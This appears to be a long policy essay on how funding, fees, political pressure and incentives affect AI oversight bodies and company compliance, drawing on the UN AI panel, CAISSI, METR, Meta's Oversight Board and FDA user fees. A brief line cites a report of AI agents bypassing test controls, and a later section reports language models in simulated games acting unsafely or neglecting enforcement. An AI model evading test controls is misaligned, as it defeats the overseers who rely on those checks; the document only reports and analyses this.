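In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The admission is important because the panel's title includes the word "independent", but it concerns the panel's ties, not the accuracy of what the panel wrote.

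A financial tie between a donor and an expert matters more when they still have something to gain. An investor in Anthropic gains when its shares rise, whereas a donor who once gave money to OpenAI's nonprofit may own none of the company. An expert waiting for a grant renewal has more to lose than one whose laboratory spent its last grant years ago. Even a renewable grant creates a risk of bias only if the expert believes the donor cares about the panel's conclusions.

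The panel's published work gives no clear sign of leniency. Four days before the Byline Times report, IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reported a warning that AI companies are unlikely to have welcomed. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected in July that the panel's preliminary report defined AI in a way that left out the people who develop it. That definition might suit the companies, but Salvaggio traces it to earlier definitions by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by the European Union, and attributes it to an attempt to appear neutral.

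Neither example proves much, partly because the donors' wishes are uncertain. Some people who finance AI companies are also deeply worried about AI, and might welcome an alarming report. Critics could attribute either a harsh finding or a mild one to the donors' influence, so nobody can tell from the findings alone whether the donors had any. A better test would compare how members with and without ties judged the same evidence before they discussed it. The panel could allow this by collecting written judgements at the start and publishing them with its final report. It could also have members without ties write the passages about a company, while the others comment in writing.

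Governments may also put pressure on the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. A rule on donors would not stop a member from softening a passage to please a government.

### Influence without payment

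Companies can influence a body even if its members hold no shares in them and have no grants or job offers from them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers think about and how they describe them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned capturing academic research and nine mentioned managing information. Seven mentioned the status that comes with being close to prominent companies, and seven mentioned capturing the media.

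Some of these channels, such as research funding, involve money, but agenda-setting and status need not. A panel that spends its meetings on dangers the companies chose to discuss may never reach those they prefer to ignore, even if every member is honest. The interviews show what informed people believed was happening, not how much any decision changed, and 17 people are too few to rank the channels with confidence. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stronger rules on ethics and transparency. Expertise is probably the best answer to agenda-setting because it lets a body choose its own questions.

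Loyalty can also bias a person's judgement without their noticing. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. Even when they could earn money by privately matching the view of impartial experts, their estimates favoured their own client. A second experiment gave ambiguous accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. They were on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined working for the company than when they imagined working for somebody else.

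The professionals had no real client to please, so adopting the role was enough to affect their judgement. Changing whom the auditors worked for would correct this kind of bias, but penalties for lying would not, because the auditors believed what they said.

Anthropic asks its trustees to help the company as well as check it. They advise its leaders, and Anthropic says Bernanke will contribute to its economic research. A trustee who spends most of the year helping executives solve problems may come to share their view of a proposed delay, even without owning shares. Brundage and colleagues would keep auditing separate from consulting for this kind of reason. Anthropic could apply the same rule to its trust by getting advice from other experts and leaving the trustees to judge the results.

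## Who funds the institution

Even when its trustees hold no shares and its evaluators are drawn by lot, an institution still needs money to pay its staff next year. Whoever provides that money can influence the whole institution without paying for a particular audit or offering anyone a job.

### Influence without orders

A funder's most obvious source of influence is its power not to renew funding. It rarely needs to threaten this, because everyone at the body knows when the money runs out.

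A funder can also earmark its money, restricting what the body may spend it on. Suppose a testing institute can spend half its budget only on work on biological weapons. It may still test for attacks on power grids, but it has only the other half for that and everything else.

Funders who control senior appointments can influence an institution gradually. They can choose a director who already shares their views, and a director they can dismiss has a reason to keep them content. Staff soon learn which projects win support, and may drop a proposal before anyone objects or move a finding from the summary to an appendix. Such anticipation is very hard to prove because nobody asked for or received anything.

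A two-year example shows why the length of a grant and the funder's share of the budget matter. A body spends B = $10 million a year. In the first year its testers find the power-grid fault, and the director must decide whether to publish it. Publishing would offend a funder that provides a share s of the budget, and would make that funder r = 40 percentage points more likely to refuse money for the second year. The body's expected loss from publishing is

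r × s × B.

The expected loss is $4 million if the funder provides the whole budget, $2 million if it provides half, and $800,000 if it provides a fifth. A director willing to risk up to $1 million of budget to publish will therefore do so only if the funder's share is 25% or less. If the funder had committed both years' money at the start, the expected loss would be zero and the director would publish regardless of the funder's share.

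A long grant postpones the pressure to please the funder but also concentrates it. A body with a single five-year grant can worry little about its funder for most of that time, but in the fifth year $50 million depends on one decision, and offending the funder then costs $20 million on average. Staggered grants are safer. If five funders each give $2 million a year for five years, and one grant ends each year, a single refusal can cost at most $10 million, and the expected loss falls to $4 million. This assumes that the funders decide independently, which they would not if they all followed the same adviser.

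### Five sources of money

| Source | Who gains leverage | How stable the money is | Whom the body answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual government budget | Legislators and the officials above the body | Secure for a year at a time | Elected politicians |
| Compulsory industry fees | The legislature, and the industry when the fees come up for renewal | Fairly steady between renewals | The government, and informally those who pay |
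| Philanthropy | The largest donors | Depends on the length of grants and the donors' fortunes | Its own directors, and informally its donors |
| Company payments | The company that pays | Ends with the contract | The client |
| Endowment | Whoever appoints the trustees | Very steady if the fund is large enough | Its trustees and charter |

No single company controls compulsory fees, but the industry can still bargain as a group over what the fees should pay for. A governance body that charges a fee for each model tested loses income if its strictness discourages companies from releasing models. A levy on companies' revenue has this effect only weakly.

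An endowment removes the threat that funders won't renew their support, but a body that spends $10 million a year would need a fund of $250 million, assuming a return of 4% a year after inflation. Few donors would give that much to an institution with no track record, and those who would might want to choose its first trustees.

### Fees for reviewing medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, is the best-studied case of a regulator that depends on fees from the industry it regulates. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay a fee for most applications and a yearly charge for factories and certain products. The FDA had to spend the money on reviewing medicines and aim to finish reviews within set times. The law lasts five years at a time. The current version expires on September 30, 2027, and the next would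 run through fiscal year 2032, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the first decade. Its *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) reports that fees grew from 7% of spending on these reviews in fiscal year 1993 to almost 50% in 2001. The fees helped the FDA increase its reviewing staff from about 1,300 to about 2,300. The median approval time for standard drugs, those without a clear advantage over existing treatments, fell from 27 months to 14.

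The improvement was uneven. For standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, approval times rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. Times for biological products, such as vaccines, went up and down without a clear trend.

Industry still credits the fees with speeding up drug reviews. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce compares an average review time of more than 29 months in 1992 with median approval times today of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority drugs. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the change, because a few very slow reviews raise the average, but the change is large on any measure.

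It is less certain that the fees caused the faster approvals. A study in the journal *Health Affairs* found that the fee programme had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA “has no impact on approval times”* (2003). Its researchers, from Michigan and Harvard, also rejected the claim that fees led the FDA to favour larger companies. The study may disagree with GAO less than it appears to, because if extra reviewers speed up decisions no matter who pays them, Congress could have achieved the same speed with tax funding. Other reforms also make the fees' effect harder to isolate. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of products from 1980 to 2022 had used at least one special designation or faster route to approval.

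Earmarking fees for drug reviews had side effects on the rest of the FDA. To collect the fees, the agency had to keep its own spending on drug reviews at or above an earlier level, adjusted for inflation. It had trouble measuring that spending, so it overshot the minimum by 3% to 10% in seven of nine years. Officials also told GAO that Congress had not funded staff pay rises, which the FDA covered by cutting other work. The share of its budget for everything else, including food and medical devices, shrank. Companies' fees paid for faster decisions, but until 2002 they could not pay for many of the activities that track a drug's safety once it is on sale. Those activities might have revealed mistaken decisions, but they had to compete for the remaining money.

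### Deadlines and later safety problems

GAO also calculated the share of FDA-approved drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. It was 1.56% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% for those approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected that with so few withdrawals, any four-year rate could jump, and that comparing the eight years before the law with the eight years after showed no real increase. The eight-year rates were 3.10% and 3.47%, a difference of about one drug in 270. GAO defended both calculations, but the FDA's argument is stronger. Some drugs were also withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the speed of review, such as doctors and patients using them incorrectly.

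A sharper test compares the FDA's decisions by how close they came to its deadlines. The agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before the deadline had a 14% chance of later safety problems, compared with 3% for other drugs. The FDA disputed the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five of the FDA's most serious label warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. In the revised analysis, the rate for other drugs rose to 5%, but the link with deadlines remained.

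*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) extended the analysis to a longer period and found that approvals pile up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then have higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that a review suffers most in its last stage, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

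Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so difficult drugs might take longer to review and reach the deadline more often. But difficult drugs should also run past it, and KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* says the original study compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that received more time and scrutiny. This makes it more likely that the deadline itself caused some of the harm.

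Carpenter and colleagues explain why an agency might hurry even when doing so harms its reputation. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and a budget cut follows quickly. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may take years to appear. The two-year example has the same structure, and the funder's decision there is whether to renew the fee law.

The fees gave the industry influence over how long officials may spend on a review, but this evidence does not show that fees buy approvals. A company pays whether the FDA accepts or rejects its drug, and a prompt rejection also meets the deadline. Similarly, an AI institute that promised to finish every test within 30 days in return for fees could remain honest and still miss the power-grid fault if finding it takes 60 days.

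Fees would be riskier in AI than in drug regulation for two reasons. A handful of companies would pay most of the fees, so they could easily bargain as a group. AI companies would also have less reason to keep paying where testing is voluntary, because they would lose little if the testing institute closed. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval, so it suffers if the agency runs short of reviewers. The Chamber warns that reviews would take longer if the fees lapsed, so the drug industry has a strong reason to keep paying.

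Fee funding does not prevent political influence either. In 2026, the FDA proposed a commitment letter with goals for the next five-year term of its drug user-fee program, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. FDA officials told a public meeting that the letter reflects the administration's priorities, including "America First" principles, according to RAPS's *Graham*.

### The White House and CAISSI

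A body that takes no money from industry can still be vulnerable to political capture. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One funder provides its entire budget, one year at a time.

The report's central claim is that CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. It came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics fear that the centre might change or tone down its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a director who has just won a larger budget from the White House has more to lose by embarrassing it.

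The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that President Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, his AI task force, and had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. It also promised continued American leadership in AI. The statement leaves open whether White House staff see test results before others do or can change them.

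A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage CAISSI six months earlier. If that is right, the department was willing to share control of the centre with the White House.

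An elected president's staff may reasonably decide which dangers a government institute should study first, but the protections for the institute's findings have weakened. The Commerce Department removed references to the dangers of political interference from its scientific integrity policy (McKenzie, 2026, *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*). CAISI's acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A dispute over one test result could therefore damage that much larger agency's relations with the White House.

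In this case the companies and the politicians may want different things. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. The House bill to write CAISSI into law would make it harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it. A rule that test results go to Congress and the White House on the same day, like the FRONTIER Act's rule for verifiers' reports, would do more to protect the results.

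### METR's rules on money

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also says it cannot take donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. The stricter rule makes sense because an employee's wealth may be mostly shares in the company being tested, and a donor who lost money because of a damaging report could stop giving.

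Refusing this money seems affordable for now. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although METR may spend it over several years. The total does not show how concentrated the funding is. If most of it came from one foundation, METR would be independent of the companies but not of that foundation, which might want alarming findings as much as a company wants reassuring ones.

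METR still relies on the companies for access to models and tokens, which it says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided. It could probably buy the tokens, since twenty large investigations a year at $400,000 each would cost $8 million. But donations cannot buy access to an unreleased model, and only a legal right would guarantee that access.

### Meta's Oversight Board

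Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The board is one of the few cases in which a technology company has paid for its own overseers long enough for the effects to be observed, although it is not an AI governance body. Meta contributed $130 million to a trust that it set up for the board in 2019, and later promised another $150 million. According to the board, Meta cannot take the money back, and the trust may use it only for the board.

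The trust protects the board from sudden punishment, because Meta cannot cut off salaries a month after a harsh decision. But the trust was never large enough to last indefinitely. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. At a 4% return, the trust would need $750 million to yield $30 million a year. The two earlier contributions together would yield about $11 million, so the board has to ask Meta for more money from time to time.

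In 2026, Meta gave its Oversight Board an additional $13 million. *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, by board co-chair Carozza, presents this "top-up" as securing the board's operations through 2028. According to techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which draws on the newsletter Platformer, Meta had already reduced the board's funding that year, reportedly planned further cuts, and may still end its support after 2028. The $13 million equals about five months of funding at the earlier rate.

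MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* notes that the board had recently criticised Meta's approach to moderation and fact-checking. Meta may have cut the money in retaliation, or it may have lost interest in the whole project. Either way, the board has two years to persuade the company it reviews that it is worth keeping. MediaPost also reports that Meta carried out about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025. This could mean that the board is influential, or that it has learned to recommend what Meta is willing to do.

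An AI company that wanted to make a similar trust more credible could commit funding for the next term several years before the current term ends. The board would then never have to judge the company while waiting to hear whether it will renew the funding.

### Can a body be too independent?

Complete independence from funders also has risks. An endowed institute whose trustees choose their own successors could become lazy, adopt an eccentric view of which risks matter, or be captured by friends of the industry, and outsiders could do little about it.

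Whether a funder's power to close a body does more good than harm depends on how often the funder would misuse it and how much damage a bad body can do. The institute in the earlier example costs $50 million a year and prevents $500 million of harm when it works well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has become useless and that the funder would notice and close it. That saves $10 million a year on average. If there is also a 5% chance that the funder closes a good institute because of an unwelcome report, the public loses $450 million after subtracting the saved budget, or $22.5 million on average. This is more than the $10 million saved, so in this example the public would be better off if the funder could not close the institute.

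Suppose a failed institute's lenient certificates also do $300 million of harm. Closing it then saves $350 million, or $70 million on average, so the power to close it is well worth having. The case for independence is therefore strongest for a body that only publishes research and weakest for one whose certificates other people rely on.

Medicines regulation gives some support to both sides. For two decades before the fees, critics complained that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs it would eventually approve, and patients suffered while they waited. Outside pressure helped speed up approvals. Yet the deadlines appear to have made some decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that a budget cut, the funder's usual punishment, can make a slow agency slower.

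A legislature has better tools than the threat of closure. It can set the body's purpose, require it to publish its methods and results, and order an outside review every few years, while leaving individual findings alone. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for an auditor of auditors, a non-profit whose standards would need the government's final approval. An official who disliked a particular report could then publicly try to change the standard for everyone, but could not have the report rewritten.

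## From honest oversight to company compliance

Honest oversight helps the public only if companies behave differently because of it. A company that thinks only of money will comply with a rule when

d × h × e × F ≥ S.

Here d is the chance that an evaluator detects a violation, h is the chance that it honestly reports what it detected, and e is the chance that somebody with authority acts on the report. F is the penalty, and S is what the company saves by breaking the rule. Pay, job offers and funding mostly affect h, though they also affect d when they make evaluators search harder. Because the factors are multiplied together, a very low value for one limits the effect of raising the others.

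Suppose a rule requires the company in the power-grid example to repair the fault before release, and its engineers already know about the fault. Releasing the model unrepaired saves $300 million. The evaluator has a 60% chance of detecting the fault, and the penalty is $1 billion.

| Chance of enforcement | Expected penalty at 40% honesty | Expected penalty at 80% honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 million | $24 million |
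| 50% | $120 million | $240 million |
| 90% | $216 million | $432 million |

When enforcement is rare, doubling the evaluator's honesty adds $12 million to the expected penalty, but the company still gains $276 million by breaking the rule. The same doubling makes the repair cheaper than breaking the rule if enforcement is likely. Below a 50% chance of enforcement, even a perfectly honest evaluator cannot make this company comply.

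Companies save different amounts, so the effect across an industry is more gradual. If savings were spread evenly between zero and $400 million, doubling honesty would bring another 3% of companies into compliance in the top row and another 46% in the bottom row.

The factors also affect one another. An agency that can pursue only ten cases a year will act on half of 20 honest reports but only a quarter of 40, so doubling the number of honest reports leaves a violator's chance of punishment unchanged. Tougher enforcement also makes an evaluator's silence more valuable to the company. Once the evaluator has found the fault, an honest report costs the company $50 million on average if the chance of enforcement is 5%, and $900 million if it is 90%. If one cent of each dollar the company spends on favours reaches the evaluator, the reward needed to keep the evaluator honest rises from $500,000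 to $9 million. A government that toughens enforcement without protecting its evaluators may therefore make them less honest.

For AI, the penalty is sometimes the weakest factor. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires leading developers to publish and follow safety plans, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Even if detection, honesty and enforcement were certain, one such fine would not outweigh a $300 million saving.

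### More inspections in Gujarat

Besides the audit reform, the researchers in Gujarat tested extra government inspections, which raise the chance of detection. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from a research network that runs policy trials, describes the design. The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts for extra inspections and left the rest as they were. The programme guaranteed each chosen plant a visit in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, an average of about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

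Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly. They suspect poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violators, so an extra visit to a plant slightly above the limit raised the chance of detection but led to little punishment.

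Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of removing the regulator's choice of which plants to inspect. In the model, the regulator has a rough idea of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. The researchers estimate that half the plants receive fewer than one of these chosen inspections a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. Inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

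A simple example shows how choosing which plants to inspect could make that much difference. Suppose a tenth of plants are extreme violators, and only they face serious penalties. A hundred random inspections would reach about ten of them, while a hundred by a regulator whose suspicions are right 30% of the time would reach about 30. In Gujarat the regulator's information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues find that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

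### Discretion and favouritism

The freedom to choose which plants to inspect also makes capture easier, because an inspector can use it to skip a friend's plant instead of a clean one. J-PAL describes a dilemma between standard rules, which stop officials from pursuing their own goals, and flexibility, which lets them make the most of limited resources. Penalties raise the same problem. California's water regulators have imposed different penalties for similar violations, which could reflect either favouritism or good judgement about each case.

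If inspections chosen by the regulator are three times as effective as random ones, favouritism would have to reduce their effectiveness by more than two-thirds before random inspections did better. But this comparison overstates the value of discretion where capture is likely, because the model assumes that the regulator wants to reduce pollution as much as it can. The model therefore cannot show how much effectiveness would be lost under a captured regulator.

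A body can assign some inspections at random and still keep most of the benefit of choosing whom to inspect. If the regulator chose 80% of inspections and assigned the other 20% at random, the total effect would be about 87% of the effect of choosing them all. The random visits would also be a check on inspectors' choices. If they kept turning up serious violations at companies that inspectors had chosen to leave alone, someone should investigate those choices.

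A regulator can inspect every leading AI company because there are so few, so its discretion is mostly over which dangers to test for and how long to keep looking. The regulator could let experts choose most of the tests and draw the rest at random from a list the company has not seen.

### Giving regulators a reason to enforce

So far the chance of enforcement has been fixed, but enforcement takes effort that a regulator may prefer to avoid. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models this choice with three groups. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, companies decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group tend to copy peers who are doing better.

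In their main numerical case, a company earns 4 when a user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs it 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines it 1.5 if the system is unsafe. The regulator receives 4 in funding when a user adopts the system, for example from a tax on sales. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing a violator costs another 0.5. The company does better by complying if

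u × x × z > c,

where u is the fine, x is the share of users who trust AI, z is the share of regulators that enforce the rules and c is the cost of safety. With these numbers, x × z must be more than a third.

The table gives payoffs when a user is willing to adopt the system. In the last two columns, users trust AI only if the regulator has a record of enforcing the rules.

| System | Regulator | Company, unconditional trust | Regulator, unconditional trust | Company, conditional trust | Regulator, conditional trust |
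|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does nothing | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If users trust AI regardless, the regulator always does better by doing nothing. Raising the fine doesn't help, because nobody imposes it.

The government could reward regulators for catching violators. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5 and every user trusts AI, regulators do better by enforcing the rules only while more than a third of companies are unsafe. Companies do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. In some of the simulations, this creates an endless cycle in which companies become safe, regulators stop enforcing the rules, and unsafe companies return. Bounties for evaluators fail for much the same reason.

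Conditional trust breaks the cycle because a regulator that stops enforcing the rules loses its funding, even when every company is safe. This works only if the funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. When Alalawi and colleagues raise that cost from 0.5 to 5, regulators stop enforcing the rules and conditional users mostly avoid AI, even systems that would have done them some good. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build up their own testing capacity and subsidise promising evaluators.

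The model also assumes that users know which regulators do their job. If a regulator that does nothing had a chance m of passing for a good one, enforcement would be the better choice only if (1 − m) × 4 exceeded its cost. Neglect would therefore be better if the regulator could fool users more than 87.5% of the time at a cost of 0.5, or more than 25% of the time at a cost of 3. Alalawi and colleagues suggest registering models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system, and having evaluators publish their test plans in advance. The plans would show whether an evaluator was thorough, though the exact tests should stay private.

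Conditional trust protects people who can refuse the product. In the power-grid case, the dangerous user is the attacker, who would welcome a careless regulator, and the victims may never have used the AI system. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their model. Its users cannot choose between AI systems, its companies cannot move to a more lenient country, and it does not fully capture the race between developers.

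### Journalists and other commentators

Most users will never read an evaluator's record, so somebody has to tell them about it. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth group of journalists and other commentators, who can investigate or simply guess. If all users follow their advice, investigation pays when

p × (b + l) > i,

where p is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the benefit to a commentator's reputation from being right, l is the loss from being wrong and i is the cost of investigating. In the main case, guesses are wrong half the time and l is 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any positive benefit is enough. If it costs 5, the benefit must exceed 9.

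When commentators investigate companies accurately, nobody uses an unsafe system. A safe company earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, even if regulators do nothing, so regulators stop checking. When commentators investigate regulators instead, enforcement is still necessary. It is then stable for everyone to behave well if commentators gain from investigating, the regulator's funding exceeds its enforcement costs, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

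Whether the press could replace regulators depends heavily on what an investigation costs. If it costs $400,000, METR's bill for computing, and guesses are wrong half the time, a commentator needs more than $800,000 of reputation at stake for investigating to be worthwhile. If nine systems in ten are safe, a commentator who calls them all safe is wrong only 10% of the time, and the stake must exceed $4 million. Few journalists have that much to gain or lose from one story, and none can demand access to an unreleased model. They are probably better placed to report that an agency has stopped publishing its findings than to discover a fault themselves.

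### Language models as players

Some of the same researchers also had language models play these games. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which newer models have since overtaken. Copies of one model played the user, the developer and the regulator in each game.

The two models reacted in opposite ways to conditional trust. In single-round games, GPT-4o players became more trusting and compliant when users could take the regulator's reputation into account. Mistral players mostly cooperated without this option, but with it, users refused AI, developers acted unsafely and regulators did nothing. Over ten rounds, cooperation among GPT-4o's developers and regulators started high and declined, while Mistral's fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of model profoundly affects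 the results. One of their hypotheses is that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes picked up from their training data.

In the media game, Balabanova and colleagues found that both models' commentators investigated when the benefit to their reputation was high enough. Regulators mostly did nothing, even in the version where commentators investigated them, which the theory had not predicted.

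These experiments are evidence about language models, but only weak evidence about governments. The researchers choose the payoffs, so they cannot learn from the equations or the language models how much a real regulator values its budget or fears a scandal. A simulated regulator also picks between only two options, answers to no minister, and cannot play down a finding by moving it to an appendix. The equations are still useful for working out what an assumption implies. For example, if regulators gain nothing by imposing fines, larger fines achieve nothing. Testing that assumption requires studying real agencies, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

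### Rewards for whistleblowers

A company's own employees often know about a violation before any evaluator does. Suppose seven engineers know about the power-grid fault, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. There is then a 30% chance that at least one of them reports it. An evaluator that detects the fault 60% of the time and is honest 40% of the time reports it 24% of the time. With both sources, the authorities have a 47% chance of hearing about the fault, close to the 48% chance they would have from the evaluator alone if it were honest twice as often.

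The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewards people who bring original information to the SEC. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By late 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion.

The reward has to compensate for a damaged career. An engineer who gives up a $600,000 salary and can then find only a $120,000 job loses $4.8 million over ten years. If a report has a 10% chance of leading to a penalty and the reward is 10% of it, the penalty must be at least $480 million for the expected reward to cover that loss. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which would make the reward at most $100,000.

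Financial rewards seem to encourage people to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in industries without such rewards. The gap is large, although healthcare may also differ from those industries in other ways.

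Securities enforcement offers similar evidence. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that cases involving whistleblowers ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, though whistleblowers may be drawn to the worst cases. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested deterrence more directly and found that after Dodd-Frank passed, fraud became less likely at firms it newly exposed to rewarded whistleblowing, relative to firms that already faced similar state laws.

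Rewards also attract weak reports. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Sorting through such tips takes time away from enforcement. Because the reward grows with the penalty, an employee may also wait for a violation to get worse before reporting it. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims, and an employee who reports internally first has 120 days to go to the SEC and still be credited with the earlier date. An AI scheme would need a much shorter period, for example when a model is due for release in two weeks.

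Employees of AI companies have some legal protection but no comparable reward for safety reports. SB 53 forbids leading developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who might find a fault. It also does not cover a tester at an outside evaluator whose boss deletes a finding. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would give AI workers, including contractors, federal protection. The SEC can reward a report only if the safety failure also breaks securities law, for example because a company misled investors about its testing.

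Employees risk their shares as well as their salaries. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public, but employees who own shares still lose money if a report lowers the share price.

### Promises without fines

The White House accord has no fines, so companies that signed it must have other reasons to keep their word. The most obvious reason is the business they would lose if the public discovered a broken promise. Suppose the evaluator detects the power-grid fault 60% of the time and is honest 80% of the time, and an honest report has an even chance of reaching customers who understand it. The company would then give up the $300 million saving only if it expected exposure to cost it at least $1.25 billion in profit.

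Customers react most strongly to faults that could hurt them. A bank may cancel its contract over a model that leaks account details, but it has less reason to cancel over one that helps strangers attack a power grid. Large customers can write safety commitments into their contracts and sue for damages if the developer breaks them. Public promises can also have some legal force, because American law forbids companies from deceiving consumers or investors.

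The threat of future legislation deters each company less than it seems to, because all of them would share the cost. Suppose a strict new law would cost each of the accord's six signatories $2 billion, and one company saves $300 million by breaking a promise but makes that law 5 percentage points more likely. The expected cost is $600 million for the six together but only $100 million for the company that broke its promise, so that company still gains $200 million. The other five have a reason to put pressure on it, provided they find out and are not breaking their own promises.

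Experience with voluntary programmes is mixed at best. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's environmental and safety programme, did not improve faster than other firms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on promises dating from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting the files that contain a trained model was 17%. The grades reflect only what companies had made public, so some low marks may be due to secrecy rather than broken promises, though secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its word.

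### Passing the test but missing its purpose

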